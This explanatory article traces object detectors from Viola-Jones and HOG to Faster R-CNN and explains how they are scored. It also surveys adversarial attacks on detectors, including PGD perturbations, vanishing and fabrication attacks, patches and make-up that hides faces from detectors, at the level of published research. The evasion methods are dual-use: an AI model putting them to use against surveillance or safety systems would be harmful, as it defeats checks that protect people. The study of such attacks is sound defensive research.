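# Object detection in computer vision: how detectors developed over two decades, and how adversarial inputs defeat them

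## What does an object detector do, and what counts as fooling it?

Object detection is the task of finding the objects in a digital image and naming each one. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Object Detection in 20 Years*, summarize it as the question "What objects are where?" and list autonomous driving, robot vision and video surveillance among its uses. A detector outputs a list in which each entry has a bounding box (an upright rectangle with a position, a width and a height), a class name such as "dog" or "bus", and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

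An image classifier gives the whole image one label from a fixed set, so a photograph of a man walking two dogs comes out as "person" or as "dog". A detector should return three boxes for that photograph, one for the man and one for each dog, and none for an empty street. PASCAL VOC, a yearly competition using photographs from Flickr, included both tasks. In *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues describe classification as deciding whether an image contains any instance of a class, and detection as finding where the instances are. They consider detection harder, partly because a guess is much less likely to succeed. A coin toss answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, whereas a randomly placed box almost never fits an object.

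Most detectors generate many candidate boxes and discard most of them. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, describe this process for YOLOv3, a 2018 detector often used in research on attacks. The network lays grids of several sizes over the image, and each grid cell produces a few candidate boxes. Each candidate has an objectness score, which is the estimated probability that it contains any object, and a probability for each class. Its confidence is the objectness score multiplied by the highest class probability. For example, a candidate with objectness 0.9 and a "dog" probability of 0.8 has a confidence of 0.72. The detector discards candidates below a confidence threshold and then removes duplicates. A real dog can therefore drop off the final list because its objectness fell, because no class probability stayed high, or because the detector removed its box as a duplicate.

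### Overlap and duplicates

The clean-up step and the scoring of detectors both use intersection over union (IoU), which measures how closely two boxes match. It is the area that the boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share a strip 80 pixels wide and 100 high, or 8,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so their IoU is 0.67. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. IoU drops quickly as boxes shift out of line, and a sideways error of a third of the box's width already lowers it to 0.5.

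Duplicates arise because neighbouring candidates on the same object tend to get similar scores. The usual remedy is greedy non-maximum suppression (NMS), which works as follows:

1. Sort the remaining candidates by confidence.
2. Move the highest-scoring one to the final list.
3. Delete every other candidate whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, say 0.5.
4. Repeat with whatever is left until no candidates remain.

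Suppose a detector puts two boxes on one dog, with scores of 0.95 and 0.90 and the 20-pixel offset from the example above. It puts two more on another dog, with scores of 0.80 and 0.75 and an offset of 40 pixels. NMS keeps the 0.95 box and deletes the 0.90 box because their IoU of 0.67 is over the limit. It keeps both the 0.80 and 0.75 boxes because an offset of 40 pixels gives an IoU of only 0.43. The output therefore has three boxes for two dogs.

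Besides leftover duplicates, Zou and colleagues point out other weaknesses of greedy selection: the top-scoring box may not fit the object best, the procedure may delete the box around a real object that stands close to another, and it does nothing about false detections. For example, a box on bare road survives if no higher-scoring box overlaps it. They still judged greedy selection the strongest baseline in 2019. Some attacks target this step directly.

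### Scoring a detector

To score a detector, an evaluator compares its boxes with boxes that people drew. Under the rules in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, the evaluator goes through the detections from most to least confident and checks whether each one overlaps a real object enough to count. Only one box per object can be correct, so five boxes on the same object count as one correct detection and four false ones. A real object with no matching box is a false negative.

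At any point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Here is a toy list of five "dog" detections from a set of images that contains four dogs.

| Rank | Confidence | Verdict | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | correct | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | correct | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
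| 3 | 0.80 | false (duplicate of a dog already found) | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | correct | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.60 | false (a bush) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each dog found adds a quarter to recall, at precisions of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.75, and the missed dog adds nothing, so the area is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or 0.69. Until 2009 the VOC organisers instead averaged the precision at eleven evenly spaced levels of recall, taking at each level the best precision reached at that recall or higher. This method gives 0.68 for the same list. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the APs of all classes.

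The box on the bush doesn't lower AP, because it ranks below the last correct box. If its confidence were 0.99, it would rank first, and the same calculation would give an AP of 0.44 instead of 0.69. AP therefore falls when a detector makes high-confidence mistakes, but any number of low-confidence ones can leave it unchanged.

VOC and its successor COCO (Common Objects in Context) apply this calculation differently. VOC has 20 everyday classes and counts a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5. Its two most used editions, from 2007 and 2012, have about 5,000 and 11,000 training images. COCO is much larger, with more small objects and more crowded scenes. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) reports 2.5 million labelled instances of 91 object types in 328,000 images. For the 2017 detection set, Zou and colleagues count 80 categories, 164,000 images and 897,000 objects.

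COCO's main score averages AP over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The box that sat 20 pixels off, with its IoU of 0.67, is correct under VOC's rule, but under COCO's it is correct at four thresholds and false at six. At the strictest threshold, a box 100 pixels wide can be off to the side by at most about 2.5 pixels. The COCO metrics listed in *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* also include AP at the single thresholds of 0.50 and 0.75 (AP50 and AP75) and separate scores by object size, where "small" means an area under 32 by 32 pixels. In COCO's notation, even the mean over classes is written "AP".

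A detector's score depends heavily on the benchmark and metric used. In the figures Zou and colleagues compiled, Faster R-CNN, a 2015 detector, scored 73.2% on VOC's 2007 test images, 42.7% on COCO at an IoU of 0.5, and 21.9% on COCO's averaged score. The drop from 42.7% to 21.9% comes entirely from stricter requirements for where the box lies, not from harder images. Research on attacks mostly uses the lenient threshold of 0.5.

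### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, state the attacker's problem in its standard form:

maximise L(x + δ, θ, y) over all changes δ for which ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, y the correct answer and θ the model's weights. L is the loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one and which training is meant to reduce. The change δ has one value for each pixel value in the image. The condition on the right limits the size of each change to at most ε, the perturbation budget. With a budget of 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. For a detector, L is typically the sum of a loss for objectness,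 one for box position and one for class labels.

The attacker solves this problem with the same gradient-based method used to train the detector. Training keeps the image fixed and changes the weights a little at a time to lower the loss. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the image, as Chow and colleagues describe in *TOG*. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss to determine whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the loss.

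The one-step gradient-sign method uses only that direction. It adds the full ε to every pixel value whose increase would raise the loss, and subtracts ε from every value whose decrease would. An image of 300 by 300 pixels in three colours has 270,000 values. Suppose that changing any one of them by one unit moves the loss by only 0.000001. Changing a single value by 8 then has a negligible effect, but changing all of them by 8, each in the harmful direction, adds 2.16 to the loss. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, this lowers the probability from 0.90 to about 0.10. Each change can be too small to notice because the attack combines the effects of so many.

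That calculation treats the loss as a straight slope, and the loss of a neural network curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the curvature by taking many small steps in place of one large one, and computing the gradient afresh after each:

new image = Π [ current image + α · sign(gradient of L at the current image) ]

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection, written Π, takes any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its original and sets it back to the nearest edge of the permitted range. The TOG attacks follow this pattern, starting from the clean image and taking ten steps of 0.008 under a budget of 0.031, on a scale where 1 is the full range of a pixel. On the scale from 0 to 255, each step is about 2 and the budget is about 8. Ten steps in the same direction could change a pixel value by about 20, but the projection limits the change to about 8. To get a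 particular wrong answer, an attacker replaces y with that answer and changes the image to lower the loss instead of raising it.

Budgets in different papers are not always comparable, even when they share the symbol ε. Winter and colleagues found that ε limits the total change in one well-known attack, but only the change made at each step in another. A low maximum change per pixel also does not guarantee that people will not notice. They measured perceptual distance from the original images on a scale that tracks human judgement fairly well. An attack that changed no pixel value by more than 7 scored 0.19, while an attack with a budget of 10 scored only 0.11.

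### What the attacker knows and may change

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. An attack made with full knowledge of the target is called a white-box attack, and most of the dramatic results in the literature come from this setting. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals and can at most send it images and observe the output. Some attacks fall in between, such as those that need the target's loss value for each image sent, which a deployed system would be unlikely to return.

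An attacker without access to a detector can compute an adversarial example on another model, the surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the target. Early attacks on detectors often transferred poorly. Winter and colleagues computed TOG's untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong output, on one implementation of YOLOv3 and cut its mAP from 78.72% to 1.88%. The same images cut a second implementation's mAP from 75.84% to only 59.47%. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found even less transfer from Faster R-CNN to the detector SSD300, although both extract image features with the same type of network. SSD300's mAP went from 76.11% to 75.80%. A drop in mAP to near zero in a white-box test is therefore poor evidence about a system whose weights are secret.

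The pixel budget is only one way to constrain an attacker. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to one region of the image or object, where the attacker may change the pixels by any amount. Its advantage is that an attacker can print it and stick it on a real object, whereas altering the digital image requires getting between the camera and the detector. Another variant, the universal perturbation, is a single pattern that the attacker computes once and adds to every image. Winter and colleagues describe such patterns as generally less effective than changes computed for one specific image.

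### Three ways to be wrong

Fooling a classifier means getting it to return the wrong label. A detector's output has more parts, so research on attacks distinguishes three main outcomes. A vanishing attack makes the detector miss objects, a fabrication attack makes it report objects that aren't there, and a mislabelling attack changes the class names but leaves the boxes in place. In one of TOG's demonstrations of mislabelling, the detector reports a stop sign as an umbrella but still reports the person and the car in the same pictures correctly. Some attacks aren't designed for a particular outcome and produce a mixture, and a few have other effects, such as moving the boxes off their objects.

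Attack strength is commonly reported as the drop in mAP, but different outcomes can produce the same drop. Suppose again that an image contains four dogs and the detector finds them all without mistakes, for an AP of 1. A vanishing attack removes two of the four boxes. Recall stops at one half, with perfect precision up to that point, so AP is 0.5. A fabrication attack keeps all four boxes but adds four false ones, each ranked by confidence just ahead of a correct box. Precision is one half each time the list reaches a real dog, so AP is again 0.5. A mislabelling attack changes two of the "dog" labels to "cat", which leaves two correct "dog" boxes out of four and an AP for dogs of 0.5. The two false "cat" boxes may also lower the AP for cats. Each kind of error would cause different problems for a car that relied on the detector.

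Attacks that aim to make a detector fail in different ways can leave it with similar mAP scores. In the *TOG* experiments, Chow and colleagues ran three attacks on YOLOv3 using VOC's 2007 test images, on which its mAP was normally 83.43%. The vanishing attack, which aims to leave no detections, reduced mAP to 0.31%. The fabrication attack, which aims to produce many boxes, reduced it to 1.41%. The mislabelling attack, which aims to keep every box in place but give each object the class the detector had thought least likely, reduced it to 1.73%. When Winter and colleagues ran TOG on YOLOv3 again, the targeted versions were much weaker, but vanishing and least-likely mislabelling still left mAP within a point of each other, at 17.22% and 16.44%, while fabrication left it at 37.09%.

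Counting false positives and false negatives separately only partly shows how an attack fooled the detector. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) links a rise in false positives to fabrication or mislabelling, and a rise in false negatives to vanishing or mislabelling. Mislabelling can raise both counts because a dog labelled a cat is both a missed dog and a false detection of a cat. For this reason, the 2026 benchmark by Winter and colleagues scores localisation and classification separately.

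Another approach is to give each outcome its own success rate, as Chow and colleagues do in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*. For vanishing, they measure the share of objects detected in the clean image that no box covers after the attack. For mislabelling, they measure the share of those objects that still have a well-placed box but now carry the label the attacker chose. Their fabrication rate is cruder, because it is the share of images in which the detector returns more boxes than before. One extra box therefore counts as much as a hundred, and an attack that erases three real objects and adds two false ones is not counted.

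Other researchers define success differently, so a success rate means little without its definition. The 2024 survey cites work that counts a vanishing attack as successful only if it suppresses every box in the image. If an attack hides nine of ten pedestrians in a street scene, its success rate is 90% by Chow and colleagues' measure and zero by the stricter rule.

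## How did detectors work before deep learning, and could they be fooled?

Most detectors built before 2014 slid a window across the image. The detector started with a small rectangle in one corner, checked whether it contained an object of a given class, moved the rectangle by a pixel or more, and checked again. Because objects come in different sizes, it repeated the scan with larger windows, or with the same window on shrunken copies of the image. Each window was a candidate box, so detection became a series of yes-or-no classifications.

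A detector that scans an image window by window has to check a very large number of windows. A window of 24 by 24 pixels has 361 × 265 = 95,665 possible positions in an image of 384 by 288 pixels, and the detector repeats the scan with other window sizes. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) tested a face detector on 130 photographs containing 507 faces. A full scan covered 75,081,800 windows, or about 578,000 per photograph and 148,000 per face.

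A sliding-window detector therefore must be fast and must almost never mistake background for an object. An early version of the face detector found 95% of faces and wrongly accepted only one in 14,084 background windows. At 578,000 windows per photograph, that error rate still produces about 41 false detections per photograph.

### Viola-Jones: rectangles and a cascade

Viola and Jones's final detector finds upright, front-facing faces using simple differences in brightness. A typical difference is the sum of the pixel values in one rectangle minus the sum in the rectangle next to it. The detector processed 15 images of 384 by 288 pixels per second on a 700 MHz Pentium III, about 15 times faster than the fastest other detector they could test.

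Adding up pixels for every rectangle in every window would take too long, so the detector first builds a table called the integral image. Each entry in the table is the sum of all pixels above and to the left of that point, including the point itself. The sum inside any rectangle then takes four look-ups:

sum = bottom right − top right − bottom left + top left

The bottom-right entry covers the rectangle plus everything above it and to its left. Subtracting the entries for the area above and the area to the left removes the surplus, but those areas overlap in a corner that is then subtracted twice, so the formula adds it back once. If the four entries are 1,000, 500, 400 and 250, the rectangle's sum is 1,000 − 500 − 400 + 250 = 350. A rectangle of 40,000 pixels takes the same amount of computation as one of four. To find larger faces, the detector can enlarge its rectangles without resizing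 the image.

Viola and Jones counted over 180,000 possible rectangle features in a 24-by-24 window, which has only 576 pixels. They used AdaBoost, a learning algorithm that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, to pick the useful features. In each round, the algorithm tries every feature, finds the threshold at which it best separates faces from non-faces, and keeps the feature with the lowest error e. It then reduces the weight of each training example that this feature classified correctly, multiplying it by e / (1 − e), so the next round concentrates on the mistakes. In the final classifier, the feature's vote has a weight of log((1 − e) / e), which is 2.2 for an error of 0.1 but only 0.41 for an error of 0.4. Features chosen early had errors between 0.1 and 0.3, while later ones had errors between 0.4 and 0.5, little better than random guessing.

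The first two choices are easy to interpret. One compares the eyes with the upper cheeks, which are usually lighter, and the other compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose.

More features make the classifier more accurate but slower. The early version, with 200 features, took 0.7 seconds per image. Viola and Jones solved this by arranging small classifiers in a cascade, which stops processing a window as soon as it fails a stage. Suppose each stage passes half of the background windows that reach it. Of 578,000 windows, 289,000 pass the first stage, about 18,000 pass the fifth and 564 pass the tenth. The expected number left after twenty stages is about 0.5. The average background window goes through only 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 stages, so the later stages add little to the total time even though they use more features.

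A real face, however, has to pass every stage. If each of twenty stages keeps 99% of the faces that reach it, the cascade keeps only 82%. At 99.9% per stage, it keeps 98%. Viola and Jones therefore set the thresholds low enough that each stage rarely rejects a face. In one example, a stage with two features kept every face in their validation set and still rejected 60% of the background.

Their finished cascade had 38 stages and 6,061 features, but evaluated only ten features per window on average. It found 91.4% of the 507 faces with 50 false detections, or one for every 1.5 million windows.

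### Gradients and parts

Brightness differences work well for detecting faces because most people's eyes are darker than their cheeks. Pedestrians are harder to detect this way because a coat may be lighter or darker than the street behind it. In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005), Dalal and Triggs instead described each image window by the directions of its edges. These features, known as HOG, separated pedestrians from background almost perfectly on the existing MIT test set, so Dalal and Triggs introduced a harder one with more than 1,800 annotated people.

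The detector first compares the neighbours of each pixel. If the pixel to the right is 40 units brighter than the one to the left, and the pixel below is 30 units brighter than the one above, brightness is rising at an angle of 37 degrees with a strength of 50. The detector divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and, for each cell, adds up the strengths in each of nine ranges of direction. It then groups the cells into overlapping blocks of two by two and scales the numbers in each block to a common strength, which makes the description nearly the same in bright and dim light. According to the lecture slides *Histogram of Oriented Gradients (HOG)*, a window of 64 by 128 pixels has 15 × 7 blocks with four cells each and nine numbers per cell, or 3,780 numbers in all. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

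A single template of this kind is rigid. A person who raises an arm, or a car with a longer wheelbase, no longer matches it well. The deformable part model, which Felzenszwalb, McAllester and Ramanan, in *A Discriminatively Trained, Multiscale, Deformable Part Model*, introduced in 2008, adds movable parts. It has a root filter, which is a coarse HOG template for the whole object, and several part filters, which are finer templates for pieces such as a wheel. Each part has a usual position relative to the root and pays a placement cost for moving away from it:

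score = root match + sum over parts of (part match − placement cost)

The penalty for moving a part grows roughly with the square of the distance. Suppose a wheel filter scores 2.0 at its usual position and 3.0 two cells to the left, and the penalty is 0.1 times the squared distance. Moving the wheel incurs a penalty of 0.4, which leaves a score of 2.6, so the model moves it. If the better match were eight cells away, the penalty would be 6.4, and the wheel would stay where it was.

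The training images have boxes around whole objects but no marks for the parts. In a later version of the system, Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2009), in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part-Based Models*, therefore alternated between using the current model to find the best part positions in each training object and improving the filters with those positions held fixed. They also combined several models per class, which helps when a class looks very different from different sides.

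The background was a problem in training too, because a few thousand photographs contain hundreds of millions of windows without the object. Most of these, such as patches of plain sky, are so easy to classify that they are useless for training. Hard negative mining selects the useful ones. The trainer fits a first model on a sample of background windows, runs it over images that do not contain the object, and collects the windows that the model accepts or only narrowly rejects. The trainer then adds these to the training set for the next round and drops the easy ones. Viola and Jones had done something similar in 2001. For each new stage of their cascade, they ran the existing stages over images without faces and used up to 10,000 of the false alarms as examples of non-faces.

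The 2008 part model doubled the best average precision for detecting people in the 2006 PASCAL competition, and outperformed the best 2007 results in ten of the twenty classes. Zou and colleagues say that progress plateaued after 2010, and quote Girshick, one of the model's developers, as saying that the gains of 2010 to 2012 were small and came from ensembles and minor variants of existing methods. The fifth and last version of the part model reached an mAP of 33.7% on the VOC 2007 images, compared with 58.5% for R-CNN, the neural-network detector that followed in 2014.

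### Why water looked like a car

The part model made confident mistakes, such as detecting a car in a patch of open water. To find out why, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (*Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, 2012) developed a way to turn HOG features back into pictures. They called the result "HOG goggles", and the work became known as HOGgles.

Their main method uses a dictionary of about a thousand small image patches, each paired with its HOG features, which they learned from about a million examples. To invert a set of features, the program finds a weighted sum of a few dictionary entries that matches those features, then combines the corresponding image patches with the same weights. Inverting the features of the water produced a picture of something like a car. The same happened with other high-scoring false alarms, including a "person" that was really cherries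 and "chairs" that were really buses. These mistakes are hard to understand from the original photographs, but the inverted pictures resemble correct detections.

HOG is designed to discard some information. The scaling step removes differences in lighting, so if a photograph of a man in a dark room is reconstructed from its HOG features, a wall, a lamp post and a chair become visible behind him. Edges can also shift slightly within a cell without changing the features. A classifier that uses only these features cannot distinguish two images that have the same ones, however much training data it has.

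Vondrick and colleagues concluded that the features caused these errors, and that better learning algorithms or more data would probably not fix them. To test this, they had 25 people do the classifier's job by judging the inverted picture of each window. The windows, about 5,000 per class, came from the part model's top detections, of which about a fifth were correct. If the participants did no better than the part model, the limit was presumably in the features. Participants tied with the model on cars, did slightly better on chairs and had the clearest advantage on cats. They did slightly worse at detecting people, perhaps because humans readily see figures in abstract drawings. When they saw the original photographs of the chair windows instead, they made almost no mistakes.

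The gap between pictures and photographs supports the conclusion, but the test probably makes HOG look worse than it is, because the inverted pictures lose some detail that the features keep. In the longer version of the work, *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015) found that a much slower method, which ran for days, recovered finer structure from the same features. People's advantage over the model on cats also suggests that a better learning algorithm could still have helped. Because every window came from the part model's detections, the experiment could compare how well people and the model ranked those windows, but not how many objects either would miss in a full image.

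### Evading and deceiving Viola-Jones

People also fooled these detectors deliberately. In 2010, the artist Adam Harvey designed make-up and hairstyles to hide faces from the Viola-Jones detector, which was then widely used. Harvey explains in *CV Dazzle* that he used a genetic algorithm to generate the images that the detector scored as most face-like. These images had dark areas around the eyes, a stable bridge of the nose and strong symmetry. His designs reverse the expected light and dark areas, for example with hair across the nose bridge or pale make-up on dark skin.

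Harvey tested five looks against four versions of the detector in OpenCV, a free software library, and reports that they avoided detection in 19 of the 20 combinations. The first look failed against the version for faces in profile. The artist ran these tests himself on still photographs with passport-style poses and lighting, and he gives a single verdict for each combination rather than a success rate over many photographs. He warns that different lighting changes the result. The designs are also conspicuous to anyone nearby.

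In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues computed an attack on the same type of detector. The cascade makes evasion easier in one respect, because a face goes undetected if any one stage rejects it. But gradient descent does not work directly on Viola-Jones. Each feature adds one of two values to a stage's score, depending on whether the feature is above or below a threshold, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the score unchanged. Sharif and colleagues replaced each hard threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, which gave them a usable gradient. They then searched for a change to the face that lowered the first stage's score below its passing threshold, penalizing larger changes.

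Sharif and colleagues' attack hid the face in 19 of 20 frontal photographs of well-known people. The mean change per face pixel, combining the red, green and blue values, was 16.06, which they describe as relatively high and noticeable. They then added accessories to the photographs, including glasses, a blond wig, bright contact lenses and a winter hat, and ran the attack again. The detector missed all 20 faces, and the mean change fell to 3.01, not counting the changes made by the accessories themselves. They made all these changes digitally and left physical tests of face-detector evasion to later work.

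Viola-Jones could also be made to report faces that people would not notice. McCoyd and Wagner (2016), in *Spoofing 2D Face Detection*, did this without gradients, using only the detector's yes-or-no output. They first tried blending a photograph of a face with a picture of granite, but the detector stopped finding the face once the blend was more than 16% granite, while people could still see it up to 58%. They then changed one random pixel at a time, moving it halfway towards the corresponding pixel of a cover image and undoing the change if the detector no longer found the face.

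The resulting images looked to McCoyd and Wagner like granite, sand or a mostly white surface, but the detector still found a face in each. No one else judged what a person would notice. The images stopped working when McCoyd and Wagner displayed them on a tablet and filmed the screen with a webcam. They then added simulated blur, noise and other camera effects to the search, and produced an image in which the detector found a face 97% of the time when filmed. The tablet and webcam were fixed inside a low-glare box, a much easier setting than a street or a doorway.

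Attackers could make a hand-designed detector miss faces and report false ones, so deep networks did not create the problem. It is less clear whether they made it worse. Sharif and colleagues needed visible changes to hide most unadorned faces from Viola-Jones, but this does not establish that it was harder to fool than the networks that replaced it. Their method relied on an approximation of the detector and targeted only one stage, so a stronger attack might have needed smaller changes. None of these experiments tested the deformable part model, and none measured the loss of mAP under a fixed pixel budget, as later work on neural detectors does.

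The part model may have similar weaknesses. Like a neural network, a linear classifier on 3,780 HOG numbers adds up many weighted inputs, so slight changes could accumulate. However, the binning and scaling that turn pixels into those numbers may absorb some of the changes.

Since 2016, Harvey has advised against using his first five looks, because they target only Viola-Jones and face recognition systems now find faces with neural networks. *Got My "Invisibility" Patch* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes these newer face detectors as inherently susceptible to adversarial attacks and studies physical patches that hide a face in black-box attacks.

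## How did neural networks take over detection?

In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a neural network on 1.2 million labelled photographs, and it classified images much more accurately than earlier systems. Researchers debated how far this result would carry over to detection. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) addressed this question with R-CNN, a detector that used the same type of network. R-CNN scored 58.5% mAP on VOC 2007, far higher than the deformable part model.

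A convolutional network slides small filters over the image and records how strongly each responds at each position. This produces a stack of feature maps, one per filter, and the next layer slides its own filters over those maps. Training sets the values in these filters, whereas people designed HOG's edge directions by hand. Filters in later layers can respond to fairly complex shapes. *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) describes one filter in a network's fifth layer that responded most strongly to circles, and another that responded to V shapes.

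### R-CNN: a network run for every proposal

A large network takes too long to run on the hundreds of thousands of windows in a full scan. R-CNN runs it only on region proposals, which are boxes that probably contain an object of some kind. An existing algorithm, selective search, makes the proposals by repeatedly merging neighbouring patches of the image that look alike. It returns about 2,000 boxes per image, and on VOC about 98% of objects overlap at least one box with an IoU of 0.5 or more.

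R-CNN stretches or squeezes each proposal to 227 by 227 pixels, whatever its original shape, and the network turns the result into 4,096 numbers. One linear classifier per class then uses those numbers to score the proposal, and NMS removes duplicates within each class.

VOC 2007 has too few images to train such a network from scratch. Girshick and colleagues therefore started with a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, a task that requires labels but no boxes, and continued training it on proposals from VOC. This second step, called fine-tuning, added 8 points of mAP.

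An earlier system had used selective search, the same proposal method as R-CNN, with hand-designed features and scored 35.1% on the VOC 2010 images. R-CNN scored 50.2% before any correction of its boxes, so the proposals do not explain its advantage. This supports Vondrick and colleagues' conclusion, based on their inverted pictures, that hand-designed features were holding detectors back.

R-CNN also made different mistakes. Compared with the part model, more of its false detections were badly placed boxes on real objects, and fewer were background or objects of another class. Girshick and colleagues therefore added box regression, which uses the network's features to predict how to move and resize each proposal. Training compares a proposal P with the true box G and computes four targets:

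- t_x = (G_x − P_x) / P_w
- t_y = (G_y − P_y) / P_h
- t_w = log(G_w / P_w)
- t_h = log(G_h / P_h)

Here x and y are the centre of a box, and w and h are its width and height. Suppose a proposal is 100 pixels wide with its centre at x = 200, and the true box is 120 pixels wide with its centre at x = 210. The targets are t_x = 10/100 = 0.1 and t_w = log(1.2) ≈ 0.18. If everything in the image were twice as large, the targets would be the same, so the regression need not learn separate corrections for near and distant objects. The logarithm ensures that a predicted width is never negative. Box regression raised mAP on VOC 2007 from 54.2% to 58.5%.

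R-CNN took 13 seconds per image on a GPU and 53 seconds on a CPU. Switching to VGG16, a larger network with 16 layers, raised mAP to 66.0%, but Girshick (2015) reported in *Fast R-CNN* that this version took 47 seconds per image. Much of the computation was repeated, because R-CNN ran the whole network on every proposal, even when two proposals were a few pixels apart and contained almost the same part of the image.

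### Sharing one feature map

SPPnet, a detector by He and colleagues, removed this repetition. A convolutional layer can process an image of any size because it applies the same filters at every position. Only the network's last few layers, which are fully connected, need a fixed number of inputs. SPPnet therefore runs the convolutional layers once on the entire image and looks up each proposal's features in the resulting maps.

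Proposals of different sizes cover different numbers of positions on the feature map, so SPPnet has to reduce each proposal's features to a fixed length. It divides each proposal into grids of 1 × 1, 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 6 × 6, 50 bins in all, and keeps the highest value in each bin for each of 256 filters. The result is always 50 × 256 = 12,800 numbers.

R-CNN runs its convolutional layers on 2,000 squares of 227 by 227 pixels, about 103 million pixels in total. SPPnet runs them once on an image whose shorter side is 688 pixels, which is about 631,000 pixels if the longer side is a third longer. Kaiming He and colleagues timed both methods with the same network. R-CNN took 14.46 seconds to compute an image's features and had an mAP of 59.2%, while SPPnet took 0.14 seconds and had an mAP of 58.0%. Running SPPnet on five sizes of the image took 0.38 seconds and closed the gap in accuracy. These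 times exclude selective search, which took another one or two seconds.

SPPnet's training batches combined proposals from many images, so updating the convolutional layers would have meant processing a large part of a new image for almost every proposal. Kaiming He and colleagues therefore left those layers fixed and fine-tuned only the fully connected ones. Girshick's Fast R-CNN instead takes 64 proposals from each of two images, and proposals from the same image share most of the computation. This made it practical to train the convolutional layers too. When Girshick froze them in a test with VGG16, mAP fell from 66.9% to 61.4%.

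Fast R-CNN also simplifies the pooling step to a single grid, typically 7 × 7. If a proposal covers 14 by 21 positions on the feature map, each bin covers 2 by 3 positions, and the detector keeps the highest of those six values. Two output layers use the pooled features. One gives a probability for each class and for background, and the other gives box corrections for each class. R-CNN had trained its network, classifiers and box regression in three separate stages, but Fast R-CNN trains them together. With VGG16, training the classification and box outputs jointly gave an mAP of 66.9%, compared with 64.0% when Girshick added box regression afterwards.

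Fast R-CNN cut processing time with VGG16 from 47 seconds to 0.32 seconds per image, again not counting selective search, and cut training time from 84 hours to 9.5. With the same network and training images, it beat R-CNN's accuracy on VOC 2007 by only 0.9 points. Its best score was 70.0%, 11.5 points above R-CNN's 58.5%, but 7.5 of those points came from replacing the original network with VGG16, which R-CNN could also use, and 3.1 came from adding the VOC 2012 training images.

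### Faster R-CNN: learning to propose regions

Once the network was fast, selective search became the slowest step. In *Faster R-CNN*, Ren, He and colleagues (2015) measured Fast R-CNN at 1.83 seconds per image, of which selective search took 1.51. They replaced selective search with a region proposal network, a few extra layers that use the feature maps the detector has already computed.

The proposal network slides a 3 × 3 window over the feature map. At each position it uses nine anchors, which are preset boxes centred on that position. The set combines three areas (128², 256² and 512² pixels) with three aspect ratios (1:1, 1:2 and 2:1). For each anchor, the network outputs an objectness score and four box corrections, defined as in R-CNN but relative to the anchor. A typical image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has a feature map of about 60 by 40 positions, which gives about 60 × 40 × 9 = 21,600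 anchors.

The anchors split the task of finding a box into smaller ones, in which the network only has to adjust a box that already has roughly the right size and shape. They also remove the need to run the network on several sizes of the image. Using one anchor per position instead of nine lowered mAP on VOC 2007 from 69.9% to between 65.8% and 66.7%. Square anchors in three sizes scored 69.8%, which suggests that the three sizes mattered much more than the three shapes.

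For training, Ren and colleagues label an anchor as an object if its IoU with a real object is above 0.7, or if no other anchor overlaps that object more. They label it as background if its IoU with every object is below 0.3, and ignore the anchors in between. After training, NMS reduces the proposals to about 2,000, and the 300 with the highest objectness go on to the second stage, Fast R-CNN, which assigns the classes and corrects the boxes again.

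Making proposals now took 10 milliseconds per image, and the whole detector took 198 milliseconds, so it could process about five images per second. The learned proposals also improved accuracy. Faster R-CNN scored 69.9% on VOC 2007. Fast R-CNN, trained on the same images, scored 66.9%, or 68.1% when Ren and colleagues ran it with their own code. Adding the VOC 2012 images to the training set raised Faster R-CNN's score to 73.2%, and adding COCO as well raised it to 78.8%.

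Ren and colleagues tested which parts of the proposal network mattered by feeding its output to a fixed detector with a smaller backbone. With 300 proposals, the detector scored 56.8%. Using uncorrected anchors as the proposals lowered this to 52.1%. The objectness scores mattered most when there were few proposals. The detector scored 55.1% with the 100 highest-scoring proposals, compared with 44.6% with 100 chosen at random.

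### Detecting in one pass

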